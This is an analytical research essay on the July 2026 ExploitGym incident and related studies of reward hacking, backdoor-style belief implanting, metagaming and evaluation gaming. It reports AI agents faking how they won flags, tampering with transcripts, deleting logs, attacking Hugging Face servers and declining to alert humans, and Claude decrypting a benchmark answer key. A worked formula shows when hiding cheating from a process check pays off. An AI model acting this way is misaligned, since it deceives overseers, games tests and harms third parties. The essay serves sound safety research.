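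METR tentatively suggests training, the ExploitGym paper or background knowledge of graders as possible reasons for the agents' mistaken belief. The paper is an unlikely source, because Wang and colleagues write that the judge gets the "full trajectory" and neither define the term nor exclude the chain of thought from it. A careful reader planning a forgery would have assumed that the judge could see the chain of thought. Background knowledge is more plausible, but at least some agents relying on it should have been unsure and taken precautions, as some did when they deleted log files they expected to be irrelevant.

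Training would better explain the near-total silence, although there is no direct evidence for it. It could have had this effect in two ways. The agents may have known that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought and reasoned from that. They would then have held a belief about the grader, which a sentence in the instructions could have corrected. Or training may only have removed any pressure to be careful about what they wrote, in which case they may have had no belief on the subject. If they had none, the last row of the table describes an omission, and "believed" is too strong a word.

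### How a guess became a label

METR does not identify the agent that first inferred a judge from the paper. The clearest early trace is PHASEONE10841's "STRICT_CAUSAL" message to the future coordinator. The label came near the end of a single line of capitals that also covered the calculated flag and the sender's remaining budget. The message gave no source for the label or estimate of how likely it was to be true. Agents wrote their messages as directory names on the server, which left little room for either.

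PHASEONE10841 also sent the coordinator a compressed file of its notes. METR does not report whether the file repeated the label or gave reasons for it. METR does report that the coordinator learned from the file that its predecessor had already inspected the source code of the controller, the server that resets the target programs, and concluded that it did not need to check the code itself. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it meant that if the notes contained a mistake, the coordinator would accept it without checking.

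The coordinator then based its plans on the strict-judge theory. METR describes its two main objectives as finding a way to make a flag look legitimately won and to erase the evidence of having seen it earlier. Each objective made sense only if something would read the transcript. An agent that accepted one of the coordinator's assignments could therefore work for hours on a task that followed from the theory without having to consider whether the theory was true.

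By that afternoon, other agents were using the vocabulary, which had begun as a guess about the grader, to describe themselves and each other. One offered itself for an experiment on the grounds that it had an "UNPOISONED_FIRSTFLAG". The agent that pressed KAM1196A to keep its promise called it "firstflagPOISONED", and KAM1196A accepted the description, reasoning that "our firstflag error lowers own value". In the lines that METR quotes, neither of these two agents mentioned a judge, a paper or any doubt.

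Some of the agents may have reached this shared belief independently. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, and copies of one model that read the same paper could easily draw the same conclusion. METR describes a similar case in which two agents introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing of the first. The agents' shared words are better evidence that the belief spread between agents than the shared belief itself, because independent readers of the paper would have been unlikely to coin the same terms, "poisoned" and "firstflag".

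Agents on the board did reject some wrong theories. When their containers began to reset without warning, one early theory blamed a shortage of memory, but it lost support after other agents reported resets without one. Another agent announced that a wave of resets "PROVES" a regular schedule and predicted the time of the next one, and others quickly pointed out when the prediction failed. The agents could observe resets, so a wrong theory about them did not last long, but grading happened after an agent had submitted and, as far as the agents knew, stopped running.

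Not every agent assumed that a judge would grade its work, either. Shortly before submitting, the agent that was more than 90 percent confident in its calculated flag considered another trick and decided that it "would fail strict judge even if raw". By "raw" the agent probably meant a plain comparison of flags. If so, it was still considering two possible graders, one of which was close to the real one.

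### BrowseComp, where the public materials were enough

A few months earlier, a different model had used a benchmark's public materials and understood them correctly. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic ran its Claude Opus 4.6 on the test and found two cases of behavior it had not seen before. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which the model suspected that it was being evaluated but did not know which test it was taking. It then identified the benchmark, located the answer key and decrypted it.

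The Decoder reports that the benchmark's public code contained what Claude needed to decrypt the answers, and that Claude then wrote its own program to do so. Its web tool could not process the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers. According to a summary of Anthropic's post, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, answers came from benchmark materials in only 11 cases across the 1,266 problems. Most of the contamination Anthropic found came from ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that contained the answers.

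Claude's inference was at least as bold as the ExploitGym agents', since nobody had told it that it was taking a test. But Claude could tell that it had the right key because the answers were readable, and a wrong key would have produced gibberish. The benchmark's answers were also the same for everyone who used it, including Anthropic.

The ExploitGym agents did equally well with the flags, the part of their benchmark that they could check in this way. Each organisation could choose whether to run the judge, and the agents could not have learned whether OpenAI ran it by reading about ExploitGym.

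The comparison is limited because Claude only had to assume that a correct answer would count, and did not need a theory of how its process might be checked. Anthropic did look at how Claude had found the answers, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether Claude expected anyone to do so.

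## Can documents about a grader produce behaviour that was never rewarded?

Researchers have shown that training a model on thousands of invented documents about a grader can change what it does, even if nobody rewards the new behaviour. These experiments bear only indirectly on the ExploitGym agents, which seem to have got their theory of a strict judge from one paper and a line of instructions they read while working.

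An agent may do something useless, such as rewriting a commit log that nobody reads, because training rewarded the habit or because it has picked up a claim about the grader. To tell these causes apart, researchers need a behaviour that a model has read about but never been rewarded for.

### How researchers implant a belief

The usual method is synthetic-document finetuning. Researchers have a language model write many articles, reports and posts that treat some claim as fact. They then train another model to predict this text, without grading its behaviour, just as developers first train models on ordinary text.

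*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A model lists kinds of document, suggests ideas for each kind, then writes realistic documents that mention the chosen fact. The main collection has 49,152 documents. The researchers then train on ordinary instructions, after removing any example that contains certain terms linked to reward hacking. Without that filter, a model that later cheated might only be copying an example.

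### Fifty-two invented biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had built that exploited supposed flaws in its grader and hid the fact. They built it so that teams of researchers could practise uncovering this behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reproduced the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using the same documents and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta.

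The grader here is a reward model, which a developer trains to predict which answers people prefer. The documents describe 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For example, they supposedly prefer recipes that include chocolate, however unsuitable, and mark down health advice that sends the user to a doctor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained and tested their model as follows:

1. They trained it to predict the documents, which covered all 52 biases.
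2. They collected several answers to each of a set of ordinary user requests. An AI classifier gave an answer one point for every bias that was relevant to the request and that the answer catered to.
3. They paired the two highest-scoring answers to each request with the two lowest, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.
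4. They held out five biases from this reward training by discarding any example in which one of the five was relevant or appeared.
5. They tested the model on the five held-out biases and on five of the 46 rewarded ones, with 100 requests for each. To test the chocolate bias, they might ask for a Caesar salad dressing.

The 46 rewarded and five held-out biases account for 51 of the 52. The remaining one is apparently a supposed bias against answers that admit to flaws in a model's training, which the researchers used separately to teach the model to hide its objective.

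DPO made the model cater to the held-out biases substantially more often than the documents alone had. Later training in concealment did not reduce this. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it catered more to the rewarded biases but less to the held-out ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the imitation result comes from errors in their filter. If the classifier sometimes missed that a held-out bias was relevant, the training set would include answers that could have used the bias but didn't, and a model that imitated them would learn not to use it either. DPO would be less affected because it learns only from the difference between two answers, and in most pairs neither would have used the held-out bias. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. The main result also depends on the training method.

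### Why the held-out biases matter

Suppose the researchers rewarded the model for recommending films but never for adding chocolate to recipes. Recommending a film has nothing in common with putting chocolate in a salad dressing, except that the documents describe both as things reward models score highly. A model that hadn't learned about the documents' claims would have no reason to start adding chocolate after being rewarded for recommending films. If this model does, the best explanation is that it has learned to seek high scores from reward models and is using what it read about them.

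Including chocolate raises the score under B, the scoring rule the model believes is in force, but not under G, the rule actually in force. It also makes the answer worse for the user, and the answer is much worse if the model leaves out advice to see a doctor.

The experiment still involved reinforcement. Training never rewarded the model for using the held-out biases, but it repeatedly rewarded the model for using the others. The model apparently learned what graders favour from the documents, and learned to act on that knowledge from DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues also got many of the high-scoring training answers by instructing the model to maximise its reward-model score. They removed the model's planning before training, but the model had still written those answers under that instruction.

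The documents may have had some effect before any reward. Imitation training lowered the rate at which the model catered to the held-out biases, so the model must have been catering to them at least occasionally at that stage. This is weak evidence that reading the documents was enough on its own, because an ordinary model will sometimes do things on the list by chance, such as giving health advice without mentioning a doctor.

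Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model and found a pattern of activity that appeared both when it used several unrelated biases and when it processed the documents. They take this as a sign that the model had connected the two. However, the same pattern also appears when the original Llama processes text about chemistry and technology, so it is not specific to graders.

### Documents with no reward for cheating

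Two months before Marks and colleagues published their paper, another Anthropic team had studied documents without rewarding any exploitation. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues created two fictional settings. In one, Claude, Anthropic's model, never reward hacks and always tries to do what the user intends. In the other, Claude hacks whenever it can to maximise its reward. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it.

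Hu and colleagues trained several models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that slightly encouraged cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. An AI classifier judged whether each model had cheated, for instance by exaggerating the phone's features, and whether its private reasoning was about maximising reward. The results below are for the two models they describe as their most capable, which are the XL model from an internal series and a model from the Claude Haiku family.

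| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "always hacks" documents | After "never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The two sets of documents use words connected with reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the topic alone would not explain why one set raised the rate of hacking and the other lowered it. The claims in the documents must have mattered. However, the "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking in a model labelled L, and Hu and colleagues do not know why.

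To see whether the effect extended to more serious cheating, the researchers next trained the Haiku models with a reward only for correctly formatted answers. They then gave each model coding problems along with the grading program, which had a flaw that let a submission replace the test. The model trained on "always hacks" documents tried to replace the test in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model without documents, and was the only model that ever succeeded. These rates are tiny, but the formatting reward cannot have taught the model to replace the test.

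The documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment make claims about Anthropic's training environments, such as that they are vulnerable to hacking, but they also describe Claude's own character. A model could hack more because it now believes hacking is rewarded, or because it has learned that Claude is the sort of model that hacks. Hu and colleagues did not separate these explanations, a weakness the bias experiment does not share. Their experiment is better evidence that documents can change behaviour without a reward for cheating, while the one with 52 biases is better evidence that the content of a belief about graders can guide behaviour.

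The "never hacks" documents reduced hacking in the XL model but made it reason about reward more than four times as often. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents argue that following the user's intentions is the best way to maximise reward. The model apparently learned a harmless belief about its grader and, with it, some interest in what the grader rewards.

### What later training removed

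Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, so Hu and colleagues tested whether the effects survived this training. They used several versions of two methods, imitation of good assistant replies and reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless ones. With every version, attempts to replace the coding test fell to zero or within error of zero. The increase in deceptive behaviour also disappeared, except under one form of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent without the documents.

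Milder effects sometimes lasted. Models that had read the "always hacks" documents still hacked slightly more on tasks like the phone review, though some of the differences may be noise. A developer would usually apply both methods in sequence, which Hu and colleagues expect would remove more of these effects.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave models enough ordinary training that they reasoned very little about reward, then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking. All the models learned to hack, but those that had earlier been trained on the "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. So a belief can stop showing up in a model's behaviour and still affect what it learns next.

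### Reinforcement can spread without documents

Behaviour that training never rewarded can come from the behaviour it did reward, rather than from something the model read. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could earn its reward only by cheating. Although the training involved only code, the model afterwards behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one in which it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it. Other researchers had already found this effect, which they call emergent misalignment.

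An agent that falsifies its transcript might do so because it learned a general tendency to cheat from being rewarded for cheating elsewhere, not because of any belief about a judge. A proper test has to vary the documents and the reward separately.

Jose and Stastny ran such a test, using ethics instead of graders. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which models that reward hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. They trained Llama on these, then rewarded it for hacking the coding problems. It then appealed to consequences much more often when justifying its answers to moral questions, although nobody had rewarded it for any moral answer. Neither the documents nor the reward had this effect alone. Sheshadri and colleagues describe no comparison model that had the reward but not the documents, so this test is clearer evidence that the two together can produce behaviour that neither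 produces separately.

### How firmly an implanted belief holds

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether documents could prevent emergent misalignment. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents in which reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, as it defended the idea in debates and rated its own hacks more favourably. But after reinforcement learning taught it to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

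Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association much more easily than they can override one the model already has. Their models had no prior link between hacking and a school of ethics, but had presumably learned from vast amounts of ordinary text that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. They tested only one model and one training environment, and say a larger or better-designed collection of documents might have worked.

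The other work that Jose and Stastny survey is similarly mixed. Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that implanted beliefs affect related tasks and persist under hostile questioning, and that about 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents can be enough to implant them. At OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues trained models on documents meant to improve the models' behaviour, but the benefits often disappeared after further training or in more realistic tests.

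Anthropic's AuditBench (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, suggests that training on documents and training on examples have different effects. Some of the models learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and others from transcripts that demonstrated it. All of them showed it far more often than the untrained model. But before the researchers taught them to hide it, the document-trained models admitted to it on about 51 percent of prompts, and the transcript-trained ones on about 9 percent. This would fit with documents teaching a model a claim it can state, and demonstrations teaching it a habit. The document-trained models may also just have been repeating what they had read.

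If the same pattern holds for graders, a model should readily learn a claim about an unfamiliar benchmark, because the claim contradicts nothing it has already learned. A claim that contradicts what the model has learned about graders in general, from large amounts of text and many rounds of reward, would have much less influence on it, even if the model repeated the claim when asked.

### Could a real benchmark paper do the same?

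*consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Hu and colleagues' results to argue that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. By the same reasoning, any paper that describes a strict grader could make future models expect one.

These experiments, however, used far more text than a benchmark paper contains. If a long benchmark paper has 30,000 tokens, Hu and colleagues' larger collection was equivalent to about 5,000 papers, and their models were trained on it three times. The 5 million tokens in Slocum and colleagues' work would be equivalent to more than 160 papers. Hu and colleagues also put all their documents together at the end of the initial training, where they would stand out most, and they give this as one reason why their results are no immediate concern for current models.

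Synthetic documents also agree with each other, unlike real texts about graders. The ExploitGym paper describes a judge that reads transcripts, but most hacking benchmarks check only the outcome, so a model that learned from the whole literature should expect a judge some of the time. Hu and colleagues also wrote about Claude by name, whereas a benchmark paper describes how other models were scored and makes no claim about how a company will score its next model.

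The risk is still worth taking seriously. Some real research on graders' flaws closely resembles the invented kind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often prefers answers with redundant spacing. A model that believed graders in general share this preference might pad its answers for a grader that doesn't. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI note that documents about reward hacking could easily get into a model's initial training data and may already have done so. Hu and colleagues expect that more capable models may need fewer repetitions to pick up a fact.

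It is unclear how much dilution weakens the effect. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that documents linking reward hacking with misalignment made a model misaligned at the outset unless 99 percent of the training text was about other things. Jose and Stastny tried various mixtures with their own documents and saw no such improvement. Both experiments used far more relevant text than a single paper would supply.

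The existing evidence therefore gives little reason to think that one paper in the training data would make a model act on a false belief about its grader. A claim that appears in hundreds of papers, guides and discussions, such as the idea that graders penalise shortcuts, could more plausibly have that effect.

### Reading during a run

The July evidence mostly concerns beliefs that agents formed while working. METR writes that the agents "read the ExploitGym paper and came to believe" that a grader would check their transcripts. The paper came out in May 2026, about two months before the runs, so there was little time for it to enter the models' initial training data.

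A text that an agent has just read can influence its next action without being repeated thousands of times, because the text is part of the agent's input. The stray metadata in Højmark and colleagues' odd-number example worked this way.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a small test that comes closer to the July case. They showed their models several news articles, one of which reported that a reward model preferred a feature such as bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer had bullet points. Sometimes they attributed the same preference to an academic reviewer or a mathematician instead. This comparison matters because just reading about bullet points might lead a model to use them.

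A Claude Haiku model trained to exploit reward-model biases responded more to reward models' preferences than to other people's, and this gap grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama version, the gap barely changed and the uncertainty ranges largely overlapped. So at least one model learned to look for information about graders in what it read and act on it, even though nobody had rewarded it for using those particular preferences. The weak Llama result suggests that this does not happen in every model.

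Jose and Stastny's work also suggests that text in a model's prompt can have effects that training on documents cannot. During reinforcement learning, they added a short passage to the model's instructions stating that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The passage largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, which training on 56,000 documents with a similar message had not done. The comparison is not quite even, because the passage was present throughout reinforcement learning, while the model saw the documents only beforehand.

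A belief formed during a run normally disappears when the run ends. The ExploitGym agents preserved theirs by posting on their message board, where an agent could pick up the theory of a strict judge without reading the paper. A belief absorbed in training is present in every copy of the model from the start. The July agents' lack of interest in disguising their chains of thought may have been absorbed in training, though METR is unsure of the cause and does not rule out that it came from reading the ExploitGym paper.

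### Belief and reinforcement in July

Reinforcement must have contributed to the July episode. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and a paper about a judge would not by itself motivate an agent to deceive one. Similarly, the model in the experiment with 52 biases had learned from reward to please graders before its beliefs about them had much effect.

But a general tendency to cheat would not explain the particular things the agents did. An agent that had only learned to cheat would have submitted its calculated flag, the easiest cheat available. Instead, agents avoided looking at their own flags and warned newcomers about them. It is hard to see how training could have rewarded that behaviour, and it makes sense only if the agents believed somebody would search the transcript for the flag. Most of the transcript tampering fits the same belief, although a habit from earlier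 cheating could also have contributed.

METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. It also could not question the research model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted research access to it, so for now nobody can check what it expected of graders before it had read anything about ExploitGym.

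## Why would an agent pay for something the grader does not require?

An agent that has a correct flag and suspects a judge might read its transcript can submit the flag immediately, or it can first spend time and take risks to make it look as if it got the flag honestly. Given what the agent believes, concealing how it got the flag before submitting can be the better choice even if it thinks there is probably no judge.

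METR's understanding was that the grader in July did not check how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, confirms that OpenAI's version of the grader "didn't check whether the proper solution was used". According to the post, many agents kept trying to exploit Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame", where metagaming means reasoning explicitly about how training or evaluation works in order to maximise reward.

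### Submit now or conceal first

Let q be the agent's credence (its degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the grader includes a process check. Let d be the chance that such a check would fail the run as it stands, and e the chance that it would still fail the run after the agent has tried to conceal how it got the flag. Let c be the chance of success that the agent loses by making the attempt, for instance because it might crash its own container. If the flag is certainly correct, the agent expects to succeed with probability

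- 1 − qd if it submits now;
- 1 − qe − c if it conceals first.

With the invented values q = 0.9, d = 0.95, e = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the agent estimates its chance of passing as 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145 if it submits now and 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.50 if it conceals first. An agent that wants to pass and believes these numbers should conceal, because doing so more than triples its estimated chance. If there is no check, submitting now is certain to pass, and concealing first lowers the chance to 0.95.

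Concealing looks better whenever q(d − e) is greater than c, which means that the break-even credence is

q = c/(d − e).

In the example this is 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11.

| Credence that a check exists | Believed success, submitting now | Believed success, concealing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.715 | 0.80 |
| 0.11 (break-even) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.925 |

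On these numbers, an agent should conceal unless its credence q is below one in nine, which is a surprisingly low threshold. An agent that knew most hacking benchmarks check only outcomes might put q at 0.3, and it should still conceal. Persuading an overconfident agent to adopt a reasonable level of doubt would therefore not change what it does.

Neither METR nor OpenAI estimates how confident the July agents were. OpenAI quotes one fairly cautious message from the board. The message cites the paper for the claim that capturing the flag is not sufficient, then warns that a calculated flag "MAY FAIL CAUSAL SCORE". Even the possibility of failing is enough to justify concealment if concealment takes little effort.

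The value of c depends on how much budget the attempt uses and how likely it is to wreck the run. An agent with no better use for its budget can ignore the first. If that lowers c to 0.01, the break-even credence falls to about 0.02, and if c is 0.001, it falls to about 0.002. It reaches zero only if the attempt also cannot harm the run. This is why an agent might reasonably delete log files that it expects the grader to ignore. The deletion hardly lowers the chance of getting caught, but even that small benefit is larger than c.

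The same inequality can give an agent a reason to stop. The agent known on the board as 49903, which was more than 90 percent confident in its calculated flag, had considered interfering with the grading program in case the flag was wrong. It decided against this, reasoning in a passage METR quotes that the trick would help only in the "remaining <5%" of cases, "while risk maybe >20%". This is the clearest example METR gives of a July agent weighing odds in numbers, although the agent was deciding whether to guard against a wrong flag, not whether to hide a correct one from a judge.

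### What would it be worth to find out?

An agent in the July runs got no score before it submitted, and it expected submission to end the run. During training, an agent that acts on a mistaken belief about the grader tends to lose reward, which discourages that behaviour. An evaluation run provides no such correction.

The agent could try to find out whether the check exists before submitting, but on the example's numbers it has little reason to. Suppose that somebody reliable would tell it. With probability 0.9 it learns that there is a check, so it conceals and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. With probability 0.1 it learns that there is none, so it submits and passes for certain. On average its chance of success is

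0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.505,

which is only 0.005 better than concealing without asking. For an agent that would conceal anyway, the value of the answer is (1 − q)c, the cost of concealment multiplied by the chance that concealment is unnecessary. So when concealment is cheap, the agent will conceal at very low credences and will also gain almost nothing from asking whether it needs to.

Learning how the check works is worth far more to the agent. If reading the judge's instructions let it reduce e from 0.5 to 0.2, its believed chance of success would rise from 0.50 to 0.77. That gain of 0.27 is 54 times the gain from learning whether the judge exists. The July agents' priorities fit this pattern. They put enormous effort into learning how the grader worked, mostly to fool it, and much less into testing whether it read transcripts at all.

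The message board should have changed the calculation, because one agent's discovery could help all the others. If a thousand agents held the beliefs in the example, a reliable answer would be worth 1,000 × 0.005, or five extra passes. A volunteer that openly submitted its calculated flag to get the answer would give up, by its own estimate, 0.50 − 0.145 = 0.355 of a pass. These agents took risks for each other, so the experiment was well worth running for the group, provided that the result could get back to the board.

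### Which of the agents' experiments could have corrected them?

Most of what the agents tried would have produced the same result with or without a judge, so they could not have learned from it whether one existed.

On 9 July, 49903 proposed trip-wires, scripts that would message the board when something read the flag file. Some agents left them running to report on the grading. METR counts 351 trip-wire messages by 13 July. Some early ones were false alarms, set off by agents that had touched their own flag files and then apologised to the board. The first genuine signals mostly showed only that some process had read the flag. That would happen whether the grader only compared flags or then also passed the transcript to a judge, so the signals should not have changed how likely the agents thought each possibility was.

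The 11 July message containing the start of the grader's command was more informative, but not about the judge. Later agents could learn from it what to watch for when setting their own trip-wires. The full command might conceivably have listed the checks to run. But a judge would probably have worked from the transcript that OpenAI recorded elsewhere, in which case it would have left no trace in the agent's container, so not seeing one there was very weak evidence that none existed.

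The agents' public sources supported their false belief. OpenAI reports that some agents had read the benchmark's code on GitHub as well as the paper, and found the same two conditions in both, a correct flag and the intended weakness. More reading would have made them more confident in that belief. Records of another organisation's runs on Hugging Face could also have misled them, since they could show only how that organisation scored its agents. Scored records of OpenAI's own earlier runs could have helped, but the agents found little on Hugging Face about how to fool the grader.

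The report that the coordinator had hoped for, on whether a volunteer had passed, could have corrected the agents' belief. Suppose that a volunteer submitted an openly calculated flag and passed. In the example, a judge would let such a run through 5 percent of the time, and a grader without a judge would always do so. By Bayes' rule, the agents' credence in a judge should fall from 0.90 to

(0.9 × 0.05)/(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31.

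That credence is still above the break-even value of 0.11, so a cautious agent would keep concealing. A second pass would lower it to about 0.02. If the agents had believed the judge was infallible, one pass would have been enough.

A script in the container may not have been able to read the verdict, which OpenAI may have recorded elsewhere. The test would also have been informative only if the volunteer submitted the calculated flag, but KAM1196A's recruiter apparently asked it for a deliberately wrong one, which would have failed with or without a judge.

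### When honest work cannot succeed

As a third option, many agents could keep looking for a genuine attack, which would be safe whether or not a judge read the transcript. If an agent thinks it has a probability h of finding one, honest work beats concealment in the example when h is above 0.50. On an impossible task h is zero, so the agent has no honest use for its remaining budget and the break-even credence approaches zero.

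According to METR, the developers estimated that such tasks made up 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's 898, or about 270 to 360. Using a slightly different measure, OpenAI found that before the incident, none of its models had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, despite many attempts.

These figures seem to conflict, since there should be at least as many unsolved tasks as impossible ones. The most likely explanation is that a model can capture the flag on an "impossible" task through some other weakness, and OpenAI's flag-only grader would count that as correct. The developers' estimate may also be too high. Some unsolved tasks may also be very hard rather than impossible.

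According to OpenAI, unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board, but weaker evidence about their beliefs, because stuck agents were also the most likely to find the board. METR explains that a stuck agent often thought of downloading another version of the target software or looking for instructions online, and both led it to the package server that held the messages.

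Some agents also used the impossibility of a task as an excuse. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### More budget, more trouble

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy, to measure the most its models could do. It found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the message board. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", and says some turned to riskier strategies as they reasoned more.

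One possible reason, based on the decision model, is that concealment takes only a small share of a large budget. Another is that an agent that runs for three days has many more chances to come across a message board than one that runs for two hours, even if both are equally inclined to use it. OpenAI's comparison does not separate these explanations. A test that did would show the board to agents with different budgets at the same point in their runs and record which ones joined.

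Past failures do not necessarily make an agent stop, either. It cannot recover the budget it has already used, so on the third day it faces much the same choice as on the first. Repeated failures should make it less hopeful about concealment, raising e towards d. With q at 0.9 and c at 0.05, the agent should give up once it expects an attempt to lower its chance of detection by less than about 0.056. If c is zero, any expected reduction justifies another attempt.

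Agents with large budgets also had more to lose, which may be why recruiters for dangerous tests looked for agents with little budget left.

### What training had rewarded

The July agents may have kept going without calculating whether it was worthwhile, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and some of its training tasks had rewarded the wrong kind of persistence.

OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post with a specific "updated" time on a locally hosted social media site. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more system privileges than it should have, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. It received a positive reward.

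In another case, on 8 May, a spreadsheet task depended on files on Google Drive, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent reasoned about it for a long time, and tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every problem can be solved as intended.

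A model that meets enough tasks of this kind could learn that a blocked task usually has another way through, and that looking for it is rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution is appropriate because, although the increase is consistent with the later behaviour, OpenAI reports no comparison with a model that had the same training without those rewards.

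If this account is right, persistence made sense with the graders used in the agents' training, and the agents kept persisting with a grader that didn't require it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Submitting a calculated flag and disguising one are both cheating. An agent that compares only 0.145 with 0.50 has already set aside the rule that it must use the specified weakness. The calculation also counts only what the agent might lose, so c excludes the damage to Hugging Face and the harm to OpenAI from a falsified record. One could add a term k for how much the agent cares about such things, so that it conceals only if q(d − e) is greater than c + k. In the example, any k above 0.355 would stop the agent from concealing.

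For a few agents, something like k was large. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. Agents on the board also vetoed a plan to email the owner of a restricted dataset through a hacked account because they considered it social engineering, though many of them kept hacking. METR found that ethical concerns rarely made a material difference to what agents did.

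An agent could presumably have ended its run by reporting that its task was impossible, but a grader that checked only for a flag would have failed it. Agents also did not report each other. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity, and found between three and six. None of them tried to alert anyone. One asked itself whether it could notify anyone and answered, "No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

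The formula also assumes that an agent cares only about its own score, which doesn't fit the agents that set trip-wires and expected to be gone before anyone could use the results.

The agents' reasoning was usually much vaguer than this calculation. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face in the general hope of finding something useful. According to the AI agent that METR used to analyse the transcripts, many also doubted that their best method of faking command output would get the judge to accept a flag. Such an agent has no definite value for e. The calculation shows that an agent's behaviour could be sensible given its belief, but in most cases there is no sign that the agent did the calculation.

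## How often have mistaken theories of the grader been seen elsewhere?

Nobody has published a rate at which AI agents act on false beliefs about their graders. Outside the July 2026 case, researchers have counted how often models talk about graders and how often they cheat, and both are common in some tests. Finding a second case like ExploitGym would also require comparing what an agent believed about its grader with the actual grading rule, and researchers usually haven't made that comparison.

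### Models that speculate about their graders

The most detailed evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The researchers examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. They defined metagaming as any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, whether or not it aims at a higher reward. An AI monitor read the model's chains of thought and marked the runs that contained such reasoning.

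The share of marked runs rose during training, both in tests of whether the model behaved as intended and in hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because the share also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

Many of the model's theories were specific. In an impossible coding task, it wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted and catch its workaround. In a test that tempted it to falsify a log, it guessed that the scoring might use a language model to judge believability, or might look for certain keywords. In a question-answering test whose instructions ruled out using code for calculations, it considered using code anyway to be sure of its answer, but complied because it decided that somebody would see the code run.

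The question-answering example is the closest to a case where an agent did worse because of its theory of the grader. The model gave up a more accurate method because it expected a monitor. But it had been instructed to give up that method anyway, so it is hard to call the result a mistake.

Safety training reduced this reasoning in some tests and not in others.

| Test | Runs with metagaming, late in capabilities training | Runs with metagaming, released o3 |
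|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score has bad consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

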